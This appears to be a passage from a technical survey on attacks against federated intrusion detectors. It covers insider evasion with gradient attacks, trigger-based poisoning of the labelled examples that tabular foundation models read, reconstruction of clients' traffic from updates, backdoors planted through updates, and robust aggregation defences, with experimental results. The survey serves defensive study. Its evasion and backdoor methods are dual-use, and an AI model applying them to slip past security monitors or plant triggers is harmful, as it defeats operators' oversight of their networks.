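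Choosing $\Omega$ is harder for traffic than for images. The detector may remain vulnerable to a change that an attacker can make if $\Omega$ omits it, and may lose accuracy needlessly if $\Omega$ includes changes that no packet can produce. The phantom-state attack exploits how the detector sorts packets into windows, and Ennaji and colleagues warn that retraining the classifier alone may not remove this weakness.

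Defending against gradient attacks may not be worthwhile for every operator. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most such defences use a lot of resources and achieve little, because outsiders can't obtain the gradients. This argument is much weaker when the attacker is a member of the federation.

### Detecting altered traffic

The defender can also leave the detector unchanged and add a second one that looks for signs of altered traffic. Debicha and colleagues placed such a filter in front of their detectors. It uses 13 small models, one for each feature, and weights each model's vote by its reliability in testing. With the better of two voting methods, average detection rose from 49–64% to 63–74%. The filter took about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier.

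About a quarter or more of the altered attacks still got through, even though the filter had trained on flows altered by the same method. Each small model uses only one feature, so it can't detect contradictions between features. With the other voting method, a decision tree's detection rate unexpectedly fell from 50% to 39% against one of the substitutes. A filter that only adds alarms shouldn't lower detection, so the runs with and without it may not be fully comparable.

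Bunzel and Siwakoti tested two ways to detect traffic altered by PANDA, both meant to protect an autoencoder-based intrusion detection system. The first measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the part of the image that encodes the time between packets, because PANDA changes only that part. The second uses a separate, small autoencoder that learns normal timing and flags windows of packets whose timing it reconstructs badly.

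| Detector | Altered windows caught | False alarms on unaltered windows | Form of the altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the error | 38,947 of 39,058 | 2 of 39,058 | Images in memory |
| Timing autoencoder | 1,323 of 1,342 | 1 of 1,342 | Packets, saved and read in again |

The last column limits what can be concluded from these near-perfect scores. The first detector examined images before their conversion to packets, and may have partly recognised values that real traffic can't contain. The second examined real packets, but saving them had already undone most of the evasion, so the original system would probably have flagged much of this traffic anyway. Neither test used packets that clearly still evaded the original system, which is the case an operator would face.

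Some failures also don't show up in the overall figures. On traffic from one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered probes for running services.

Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker doesn't know about their detectors and left adaptive attackers to future work. An adaptive attacker would add the second detector to the search as a constraint and accept only changes that don't raise an alarm from either detector. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could also keep the timing close to normal and alter other packet fields. Their results therefore apply to one known attack that changes one known group of features.

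### Poisoning the examples a model reads

Evasion and poisoning are harder to distinguish in some newer models. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many other tables, and an operator can use it for intrusion detection without training it further. The operator gives it some labelled flows, known as the context, along with a new flow, and the model predicts the new flow's label. The model's weights never change, but its predictions depend on the context.

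Nassiri and colleagues attacked two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, by corrupting the context, a set of 2,000 labelled flows given to each model. They added a trigger to a few of the flows and labelled those benign. The trigger set some features to a value ten standard deviations above the mean. With ten poisoned flows from CICIDS2017 in the context, the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time against TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% against TabICL. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed, even when a fifth of the context was poisoned.

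Wrong labels without a trigger had much less effect. With a fifth of the context's labels flipped, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate and TabICL was 88.2% accurate. Another attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows went into the context. Filling up to a fifth of it with flows that closely resembled the opposite class caused no systematic harm, though other ways of choosing flows might.

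An XGBoost model trained on clean data classified none of the triggered attacks as benign, which suggests that the trigger doesn't work through ordinary evasion, at least on XGBoost. The model might still be vulnerable if its training data included the poisoned examples. The experiment changed only feature tables, and the trigger value is so far outside the normal range that it would be easy to spot and perhaps impossible to send.

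The attack resembles evasion in that the attacker acts after training and leaves the model unchanged. In every other respect it works like a backdoor. The resemblance to a backdoor matters more to an operator, because the stored examples need the same protection as training data. Repair is much easier than with an ordinary backdoor, however, because the operator can remove the backdoor by finding and deleting the poisoned examples, without retraining the model.

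## What federation changes about evasion

Members of the federation already have the detector, so they can try to evade it without querying it, training a substitute or changing the traffic blindly, as an outsider would have to. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) points out that the server sends the model to its clients for training, so any malicious client may be able to read the parameters. The paper concludes that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion.

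### A copy of the detector

A client's copy of the model may be out of date if the client has joined only an intermediate round, which Kairouz and colleagues call "stale" white-box access. A phone in a cross-device federation might have only stale access, while a company in a cross-silo federation normally gets every new version. In intrusion detection, even small clients tend to have fresh access, because a home gateway, like those in DÏoT, needs the latest model to classify its own traffic. An intruder can also get the model without joining the federation, by copying it from one poorly secured gateway.

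With the parameters, the attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, which repeats the step

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+a\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(G(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every feature by an amount $a$ in the direction that increases the loss for the true label $y$, and $\Pi$ brings the result back within the allowed changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. An insider can also run slow query attacks on its own copy of the model, where nobody logs the queries.

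### Why checks on updates miss it

In training round $t$, client $i$ computes its update from the global model and its own data. Later, the evader computes a change to an attack flow $x$ from the finished model, using the score $f$ from the previous section:

$$u_i=\text{Train}(G_t,\,D_i),\qquad\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Omega} f(x+\delta)$$

The update contains neither $x$ nor $\delta^{*}$. A client that plans to evade the detector can train honestly in every round and send the same update as an honest client with the same data. Any check the server runs on the update, whether of its length, direction or accuracy, would flag both clients equally often. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the attacker can compute the attack entirely on its own machine after training, so neither the server nor other clients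 can detect it during training.

A combining rule can change how robust the model is, but it can't identify the client that will later attack it. An experiment on network traffic is consistent with this. Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, tested a rule that compares which features each client's model relies on and excludes the outliers. With 30% of clients flipping labels, the rule raised accuracy from 67.8% to 91.4%. Under an FGSM evasion attack, it raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.8%. Some other rules did a little better against evasion, and FLAME reached 78.2%.

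### Attacking without the shared model

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) doubt that clients can always access the model's parameters. For example, Google's Gboard keyboard trains its model inside an app, and an attacker would have to break the app's protection to get the parameters. The paper therefore studies malicious clients that have only their own training data and use it to train a substitute model.

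How well such an attack transfers depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. Let $g$ be the gradient of the real detector's loss and $g'$ that of the substitute. For a small change of length $\varepsilon$, an insider can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$. An attacker who follows the substitute's gradient raises it by about $\varepsilon\,g\cdot g'/\|g'\|$. The second amount divided by the first is

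$$R=\frac{g\cdot g'}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the gradients. The password-guessing detector in the previous section had weights of −0.5, −1.0 and +0.4. A substitute with weights of −1.0, −0.2 and +0.4 would have a cosine similarity of 0.66 with it. If the attacker could change all three features freely, the transferred attack would be about two-thirds as effective as an insider's.

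Li and colleagues tested the attack only on images. In the main experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 equally among 100 clients with IID data and trained ResNet50, a large image classifier. They measured the transfer rate, which is how often an altered image that fooled the substitute also fooled the shared model. The rate counts only images whose original versions both models classified correctly.

With one client's data, the basic attack had a transfer rate of about 3%. Starting from a pretrained model and adding modified copies of the training images raised this to 36%. With a stronger attack method and three clients' data, the rate exceeded 80%. A small federation was easier to attack, and a single malicious client among ten achieved more than 60%. Substitute models trained on other images from a similar distribution did worse, so part of the attacker's advantage came from having actual training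 data.

Despite these high rates, Li and colleagues found federated models more robust than centrally trained ones. They stopped training both at about the same accuracy on ordinary images, then tested them with a white-box PGD attack. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary and altered images, with and without adversarial training.

| Comparison | Central: ordinary | Central: altered | Federated: ordinary | Federated: altered |
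|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, equal accuracy | 90.2% | 0.01% | 90.3% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, equal accuracy | 81.2% | 23.3% | 80.1% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, full training | 89.5% | 46.1% | 81.1% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet200, adversarial training, full training | 55.6% | 32.8% | 54.9% | 41.1% |

Without adversarial training, the difference on CIFAR-10 is meaningless because both models failed almost completely. With adversarial training, the federated model was clearly more robust than a central model whose training was stopped early to match its accuracy. But an operator wouldn't stop training early for that reason, and the fully trained central model was both more accurate and more robust than the federated one. On ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs, the federated model remained more robust even after full training. Federation may therefore make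 a model somewhat more robust, but this evidence is too mixed for a defender to rely on.

Li and colleagues attribute the robustness to training on separate data and to averaging. Transfer rates fell as more clients took part in each average and as the clients' data became more different. However, these tests mostly used centrally trained substitutes, so part of the decline may reflect a growing mismatch between central and federated training. When the attacker used federated training for the substitute, the transfer rate rose as high as 99%. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on $R$ that is smaller for federated models, but this doesn't show that $R$ itself is smaller.

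### Clients with different models and different data

In plain FedAvg, every client receives the same model, so an attack on one copy works equally well on all of them. In some federations, each client trains the shared model further on its own data and keeps the result. An insider then has a model that is similar to the victim's but not identical.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, derive a bound for this case. They use FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises a client's model for moving too far from the global one. Let $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and the victim's data. The distance between the two sets of data is

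$$d=\sum_{c}\big|p_V(c)-p_A(c)\big|$$

If a hosting company's flows are 60% scans and 40% benign, and a clinic's are 5% scans and 95% benign, then $d$ is 1.10. For two clinics with 5% and 10% scans, it is 0.10.

The derivation starts from the global model that both clients receive, so their models are identical at first. Each local training step then adds a difference that is at most proportional to $d$ and can also enlarge the existing difference by a factor $b$. After $m$ steps, the losses of the two models on an altered input $x'$ satisfy

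$$\big|\ell_A(x')-\ell_V(x')\big|\;\le\;\iota\,\eta\,d\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,g_l$$

Here $\iota$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_l$ is the largest gradient of the attacker's model at the corresponding step. The printed theorem has a plus sign before the last sum, but the derivation gives a product.

If $d$ is zero, the bound is zero too, and an input that fools the attacker's model produces the same high loss on the victim's. If $d$ is large, the losses can differ but don't have to, so the bound can't guarantee that a site with unusual data is safe. The bound also depends only on the mix of classes, although two sites with the same share of scans can record very different scans.

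Xiong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the models grew. The gap in loss also tended to grow with $d$, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, where 1 means the two always rise together. But the differences between clients gave no useful protection, because undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the altered images correctly, whether the data were IID or not.

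### Rebuilding traffic from updates

In a federation, the server doesn't record clients' traffic, but it can sometimes reconstruct it from their updates. The reconstructed traffic helps an attacker who needs examples of a victim's benign traffic to imitate. In *FedDef*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of reconstruction attack on intrusion detectors with an honest-but-curious server.

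If a client trains on a single flow, the server can recover that flow exactly. Each unit in a neural network's first layer multiplies the features by weights and adds a constant, the bias. For a flow $x$, the gradients for one unit's weights $W_i$ and bias $b_i$ are related by

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}\,x$$

Suppose the bias gradient is 0.2 and the weight gradients are 0.4, 0.1 and 2.0. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2, 0.5 and 10, which are the duration, kilobytes sent and replies of the password-guessing flow from the previous section. With two or more flows in a batch, the gradients add up and the division gives only a blend of the flows. The server can then use a slower method. It guesses a flow and its label, computes the resulting gradient, and adjusts the guess until this gradient resembles the one it received.

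The team used rebuilt traffic against Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of several small autoencoders. Kitsune gives traffic an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In one test, the attacker rebuilt 100 malicious flows one at a time, early in training, then altered them with PGD. The last two columns show how many of the altered flows Kitsune flagged. In the FedDef column, the clients had protected their updates with FedDef, the team's own defence.

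| Dataset | Alarm threshold | Average score before alteration, no defence | Flagged, no defence | Flagged, FedDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16% | 100% |
| Mirai | 0.35 | 0.41 | 4% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0% | 100% |

On KDD99 and UNSW-NB15, the average rebuilt attack was already below Kitsune's detection threshold before any alteration. Kitsune would have missed many of these flows unaltered, so the alteration doesn't account for all the evasion. On Mirai, the alteration clearly increased evasion.

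FedDef replaces a client's data with invented data before each training step. It chooses invented data that is far from the real flows but produces nearly the same gradient, so the model still learns while the server reconstructs the wrong flows. With the recommended settings, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, and training took about 35% longer.

The 100% detection rates in the last column are weak evidence that the detector is robust. Kitsune flagged those flows because the server had reconstructed unrealistic data, with average scores between 0.77 and 1.24 even before the alteration. An attacker who started from its own working attack traffic wouldn't depend on the reconstruction. FedDef protects the clients' data, but someone who has the model can evade the detector as easily as without FedDef.

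Reconstruction may also be harder in practice. In these tests, clients took only one training step per round, while FedAvg clients often take many before sending an update. Reconstruction by guessing became unreliable late in training, when gradients are small. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates from the server. The attack ended with altered features, and Chen and colleagues left constructing real packets to future work.

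### Adversarial training in a federation

Since the server can't identify a future evader, the main defence is to make the model itself harder to evade. Federated adversarial training does this without collecting the clients' traffic:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client selects part of its data and alters it with an evasion attack on its own copy of the model.
3. It keeps the correct labels and trains on the altered and unaltered examples together.
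4. It sends its update to the server, which averages the updates as usual.
5. The clients later create new altered examples, because the model has changed and the old ones may no longer fool it.

Kim and colleagues altered half of each client's data with ten PGD steps. If a PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, generating new examples on every pass would increase the computation for local training roughly sixfold. Clients can save time by regenerating the examples less often. In Singh and colleagues' system, which ran clients on Raspberry Pi computers, adversarial training added 6.9 seconds to each round. With all the system's defences, a round took 28.2 seconds, almost twice as long as with FedAvg. Singh and colleagues say this may be too demanding for battery-powered sensors. Altering fewer examples reduced the total overhead from 97% to 43% but lowered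 robustness by about two points.

Kairouz and colleagues list three other difficulties. A model may need to see its examples many times to become robust, but a device that rarely takes part contributes each example only a few times. Nobody can inspect all the data beforehand to decide how large the alterations should be. A malicious client could also poison the training to weaken the protection.

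#### Results on images

Kim and colleagues compared insiders with outsiders in a federation of 40 clients with non-IID data. The outsider used a separately trained model as a substitute. In the personalised federation, each client had its own mixture of three shared models. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Altered by an outsider | Altered by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
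| FedAvg | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66% | 62% | 48% |

Being a member of the federation helps an attacker most when the operator uses a defence. Without one, insider access made little difference because the outsider's attack already worked almost every time. Adversarial training stopped most of the outsider's attacks but far fewer of the insider's, since the insider could search the defended model for weaknesses. On a dataset of news articles, accuracy after adversarial training was 61% against outsiders and zero against insiders.

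Personalised models reduced this advantage but considerably lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. A simpler option is to let each client train the finished FedAvg model a little longer on its own data. This also made attacks transfer less well, although accuracy eventually fell as the models became too specialised.

Xiong and colleagues tested federated adversarial training when each client has different data. The table gives the accuracy of VGG11, an image classifier, under VMIFGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer well to other models.

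| Dataset and client data | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 86.1% | 47.5% |
| SVHN, IID | 95.7% | 43.1% |
| SVHN, non-IID | 93.6% | 27.6% |

The bound derived by Xiong and colleagues suggests that attacks should transfer less well between clients with different (non-IID) data, yet the defended models did much worse in the non-IID tests. Non-IID data seem to have harmed the defence more than they hindered the attack. The comparison is imperfect because clients made three passes over their data per round in the non-IID tests and one in the IID tests. Xiong and colleagues also added a filter that learns to weaken fragile patterns in the input image. It raised accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images by 1.7 points with IID data and 5.1 points with non-IID data. The filter treats its input as a grid of pixels, so it wouldn't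 work directly on a flow record.

#### Results on traffic

Accuracy under attack is higher in tests on traffic than in tests on image classifiers, but this doesn't show that detectors are easier to protect. Singh and colleagues divided Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from industrial and other devices, among 100 clients, each with only three classes. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy from 71.2% to 87.6% under FGSM with changes of up to 0.1 per feature. The complete system reached 89.3% against the same attack and 84.7% against 20-step PGD.

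The attack worked on 40 weighted mixtures of traffic features rather than on the features themselves. The mixtures came from principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data. Changing one mixture can require changes to many original features, including some the attacker doesn't control. The test therefore included changes that no sender could make, and may have left out realistic ones such as a large delay.

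In *Spectre-Fed*, Ullah, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much better results with a detector for connected devices. Training gives equal weight to ordinary and altered examples. Clients add random noise to their updates for privacy and reduce it over time, and the server combines the updates using a trimmed mean. They say that privacy noise or adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by 5–15%, but that Spectre-Fed's client-side defences lower it by only 0.01%. The detector's accuracy was 99.72% on unaltered traffic and 99.34% under FGSM.

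The FGSM attack took only one step and could change each feature by at most 0.01, a tenth of the limit in Singh and colleagues' test. If the features ran from 0 to 1, that was 1% of each one's range. An attacker who can stretch a two-second flow to five seconds isn't bound by such a limit, so the result is weak evidence of protection against realistic evasion.

*Federated Learning for Distributed IoT Security* reports less favourable results. Its system, HADA-FL, kept 66–73% accuracy under strong FGSM, ten-step PGD and label-flipping attacks, up to 22 percentage points more than FedAvg. Differences in attack strength could explain much of the gap between HADA-FL and Spectre-Fed. Both papers report accuracy, which can't be converted into an attack success rate.

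## Limiting and comparing client updates

Unlike evasion, poisoning works through the updates that clients send. A server can therefore defend against both backdoors and accuracy-lowering poisoning by using robust aggregation, which replaces FedAvg with a combining rule that a few malicious clients can't easily influence. Some rules compare the updates with each other and drop outliers, while others limit how large an update can be.

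Plain averaging offers no such protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client can force a weighted average to any value it wants. The proof uses essentially the same method as model replacement. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything at all.

### One parameter and ten clients

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and one parameter makes the model respond to a backdoor's trigger. The trigger rarely occurs in ordinary traffic, so honest training barely changes this parameter. The eight honest clients send updates of −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the two malicious clients send 0.8 each. The honest updates cancel, so the mean of 0.16 comes entirely from the attackers.

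The coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, removes the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$g_k=\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i\in U_k}u_{i,k}$$

Here $u_{i,k}$ is client $i$'s change to parameter $k$, and $U_k$ is the set of clients whose values remain after trimming. If the server trims three values per side, it keeps 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the result is about 0.01. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed this rule in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), assuming that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which keeps honest values close together. The server must also trim at least as many values per side as there are malicious clients.

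Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the server gives each client a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2$$

Krum then adopts the one update with the lowest score. If the score counted every client, an attacker could easily manipulate it by sending a distant update that shifts the centre of all updates towards another malicious client's update. With $f=3$ in the example, each score covers five neighbours. A malicious client has only one close neighbour and scores about 2.5, while an honest client that sent 0 scores 0.001. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so the server uses updates from more honest clients.

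Krum's proof requires honest updates to be independent estimates of the same gradient, with little spread. With ten clients, three of them attackers, the gradient must be at least about nine times as long as an honest update's typical deviation from it. Updates from sites with different traffic are unlikely to agree so closely. The condition also becomes harder to meet late in training, when gradients are small.

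Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $M$, and the server can also add random noise to the average:

$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i}{\max(1,\|u_i\|/M)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Clipping works if honest updates are rarely longer than $M$ and the backdoor requires a longer one. Adding noise works if enough can be added to remove the backdoor while preserving what the honest clients have learned. In the example, a limit of 0.3 reduces the mean from 0.16 to 0.06, which still leaves the attackers some influence.

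Now suppose the trigger uses a feature that also matters in ordinary traffic, such as the gap between packets. The honest clients change the parameter too, by −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the attackers still send 0.8 each.

| Combining rule | Honest clients near 0 | Honest clients also move the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest clients only | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.16 | 0.48 |
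| Clipping at 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean, three per side | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Krum | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum, seven of ten | 0.00 | 0.70 |

In the right-hand column, the attackers' values lie within the honest range. Trimming removes one of them but also removes the honest 0.9 and 1.0, and the result is further from the honest mean than a plain average. Krum picks a malicious update because the two attackers' values are close to each other and to the honest values 0.7 and 0.9. Clipping limits the honest clients as well as the attackers. A real model has thousands of parameters, so a single parameter would hardly affect Krum's choice, but whole updates can overlap in the same way.

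If the two clients that sent 0.8 in the left-hand column were honest sites, and the only ones to have recorded a new attack, trimming and Krum would discard what they had learned.

### What the guarantees cover

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how far a combining rule can stray in the worst case. Let $F$ be the rule's result, $S$ the set of honest clients and $\bar u_S$ the mean of their updates. The robustness coefficient is the largest possible value of

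$$\frac{\|F-\bar u_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2}$$

The numerator is the squared error, and the denominator is the spread of the honest updates. Practitioners often preferred multi-Krum to Krum, but this paper was the first to prove that multi-Krum, which selects the $m$ best-scoring updates in one go, is robust. When it selects seven of ten updates and there are up to three attackers, the paper's bounds put the coefficient between 3 and about 7.8, so the worst-case error is 1.7 to 2.8 times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean.

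The paper also gives a lower bound for every rule for combining updates, which is 0.75 when three of ten clients are attackers. No rule can guarantee an error far below the spread of the honest clients' updates, and a backdoor that needs only a small change may fit within that error. Non-IID data increase the spread, which lets the attacker make larger changes.

An attacker can also exploit the trimmed mean by shifting each parameter slightly without standing out, since the small shifts add up across parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without strong assumptions about how each parameter's values vary, the error of the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a small detector with 2,319 parameters, that is a factor of about 48, ignoring constants. Better estimators exist but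 have tended to be slow. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one with strong error bounds whose running time grows almost linearly with input size, and reports that it nullified many existing poisoning attacks.

When clipping limits each update's length to $M$, $f$ attackers among $n$ clients can move the average by at most $fM/n$ per round. Whether that is enough to stop a backdoor depends on the task. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. An attacker who took part in every round, alongside 29 honest clients, tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little noise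 then helped.

Defences did less well in other tests. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. On DÏoT, the combination of clipping and noise failed outright. Dao and colleagues found that no robust combining rule they tested reliably stopped attackers who kept optimising the trigger during training.

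### Ten industrial sites, two of them malicious

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison on network traffic. They simulated ten oilfield sites using 222,947 flows from the Edge-IIoTset dataset, with one benign class and 14 attack classes. They divided the flows among the sites using a Dirichlet distribution (α = 0.5), trained a small neural network for 30 rounds, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

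Their own system, PVBRF-ID, compares each update with a reference. The servers train the current model on a root set, here 1,500 clean flows, to get a reference update $r$. They accept a site's update $u$ only if

$$\|u\|\le 3.5\,\|r\| \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(u,r)\ge -0.3$$

The first condition limits the length of each update. The second rejects updates that point clearly against the reference, but allows some disagreement because honest sites have different traffic.

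In the experiments below, two of the ten sites were malicious. For label flipping, they replaced each label with the next one in the list. For sign flipping, they multiplied their updates by −4. For the backdoor, they set three features to a fixed value in half of their attack flows and labelled those flows benign. For the last column, they also tripled the backdoor update.

| Combining rule | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, label flipping | Macro-F1, sign flipping | Macro-F1, backdoor | ASR, backdoor | ASR, tripled backdoor |
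|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.706 | 0.673 | 0.091 | 0.693 | 100% | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.677 | 0.650 | 0.685 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 40.1% | 0.4% |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 100% | 87.2% |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | Not run | 0.688 | 0.688 | 99.3% | 4.8% |

Label flipping lowered FedAvg's macro-F1 by only 0.033. The backdoor lowered it by 0.013, yet every triggered attack was classified as benign. PVBRF-ID rejected 90% of the updates with flipped labels but accepted the backdoor updates, because they were small and pointed in much the same direction as the reference. Sign flipping severely degraded FedAvg, but every robust rule prevented most of the damage. Poisoning that lowers accuracy can therefore do far more harm than the label-flipping result suggests, though in this test it was also much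 easier to filter out than the backdoor.

Trimmed mean did best against the plain backdoor, and the choice of trigger probably helped. The researchers put the trigger in the three of their 80 features least correlated with any class. Honest training should change the parameters for such features very little, as in the left-hand column of the ten-client example. A trigger in features that honest sites also learn from might survive trimming more often, but the researchers didn't test this. They also set the trigger in a feature table without showing that packets could produce it.

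With Multi-Krum, the backdoor worked fully in five seeds and hardly at all in the other five, according to the text, although the reported mean of 40.1% fits four successes better. Multi-Krum either keeps or drops each update whole, so the outcome depends on whether the malicious updates rank among the best seven. An operator trains a federation only once and wouldn't know which outcome they got.

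Clipping shortened each accepted update to at most the length of the reference. This stopped the tripled backdoor but not the plain one, even though the two updates have the same direction and about the same length after clipping. The acceptance test may explain the difference. The median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference, so tripling an update of that length would make it 3.66 times as long, and the servers would reject it for exceeding the limit of 3.5. The few tripled updates that passed may have been strong enough to plant the backdoor without clipping, but clipping reduced them to ordinary strength, so honest training could have erased their effect between attacks.

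Aljumaily and colleagues reduced the plain backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by adding noise and limiting each parameter of the average based on how far the reference update moved that parameter. At their middle noise level, the ASR fell to 15.0%, and macro-F1 without an attack fell to 0.680. More noise lowered the ASR to 9.1% but also lowered macro-F1 to 0.615. Trimmed mean did better on both measures without any noise.

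### Honest sites that look malicious

The same study measured how often each rule excluded honest sites in runs with no attackers. It ranked the sites by how much their mix of traffic differed from the root set's, then compared the most typical third with the least typical third.

| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Accepted from typical sites | Accepted from unusual sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVBRF-ID, length limit 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
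| PVBRF-ID, length limit 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| PVBRF-ID, length limit 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |

Multi-Krum keeps seven of ten updates whether or not anyone is attacking, and the three it drops come mostly from unusual sites, like the hosting company in the earlier example. The other sites then learn less about attacks they rarely see. Training with other sites raised one site's recall from 38% to 61% for password attacks and from 73% to 100% for man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two machines.

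The damage was limited here, since multi-Krum's macro-F1 without an attack was only 0.016 below FedAvg's. The sites also took part in all 30 rounds, so multi-Krum accepted updates from even an unusual site about twelve times. A site that it excluded every time would fare worse.

PVBRF-ID avoids the problem only with a loose length limit, which lets most of the tripled backdoor through. The researchers chose the limit of 3.5 using one of the ten seeds on which they later tested it. An operator would have to find a suitable limit without knowing whether any of the calibration sites were malicious.

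### When the server can't see the updates

All of these rules need to examine individual updates, and secure aggregation exists to hide them. In the usual scheme, every pair of clients agrees on a random number as a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If $p_{ij}$ is the mask shared by clients $i$ and $j$, client $i$ sends

$$y_i=u_i+\sum_{j>i}p_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}p_{ij}$$

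Each $y_i$ looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) surveys this and related methods. A client that drops out mid-round leaves masks that don't cancel. In the original protocol, which *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes, the remaining clients help the server remove them. A second mask protects the update of any client that the server falsely reports as missing.

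With secure aggregation, the server in the ten-client example would see only the total of 1.6, so it couldn't trim, score or clip individual updates. Ten honest clients sending 0.16 each would produce the same total. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, list inspecting updates among the things a server can do only without secure aggregation. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes the same tension and suggests looking for simple warning signs that reveal little about the clients' data.

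Giving up secure aggregation can reveal what traffic each site sees, and a company may not want its partners to know which attacks it suffers. In the PVBRF-ID experiments, an honest-but-curious server could use plain updates to estimate each site's mix of traffic classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the estimated and true mixes. The class that most distinguished a site from the others was among the server's top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

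Two servers can together perform many of the checks that a single server cannot when client updates are hidden from it. A client splits each value into two random-looking shares, for example 0.8 into 5.3 and −4.5, and sends one to each server. Neither share alone reveals anything about the value. To compare an update with a known reference, each server multiplies its share by the reference, and the two results add up to what multiplying the full update would give. To calculate squared lengths and distances, the servers must also exchange disguised values. They then reveal only whether they accept the update.

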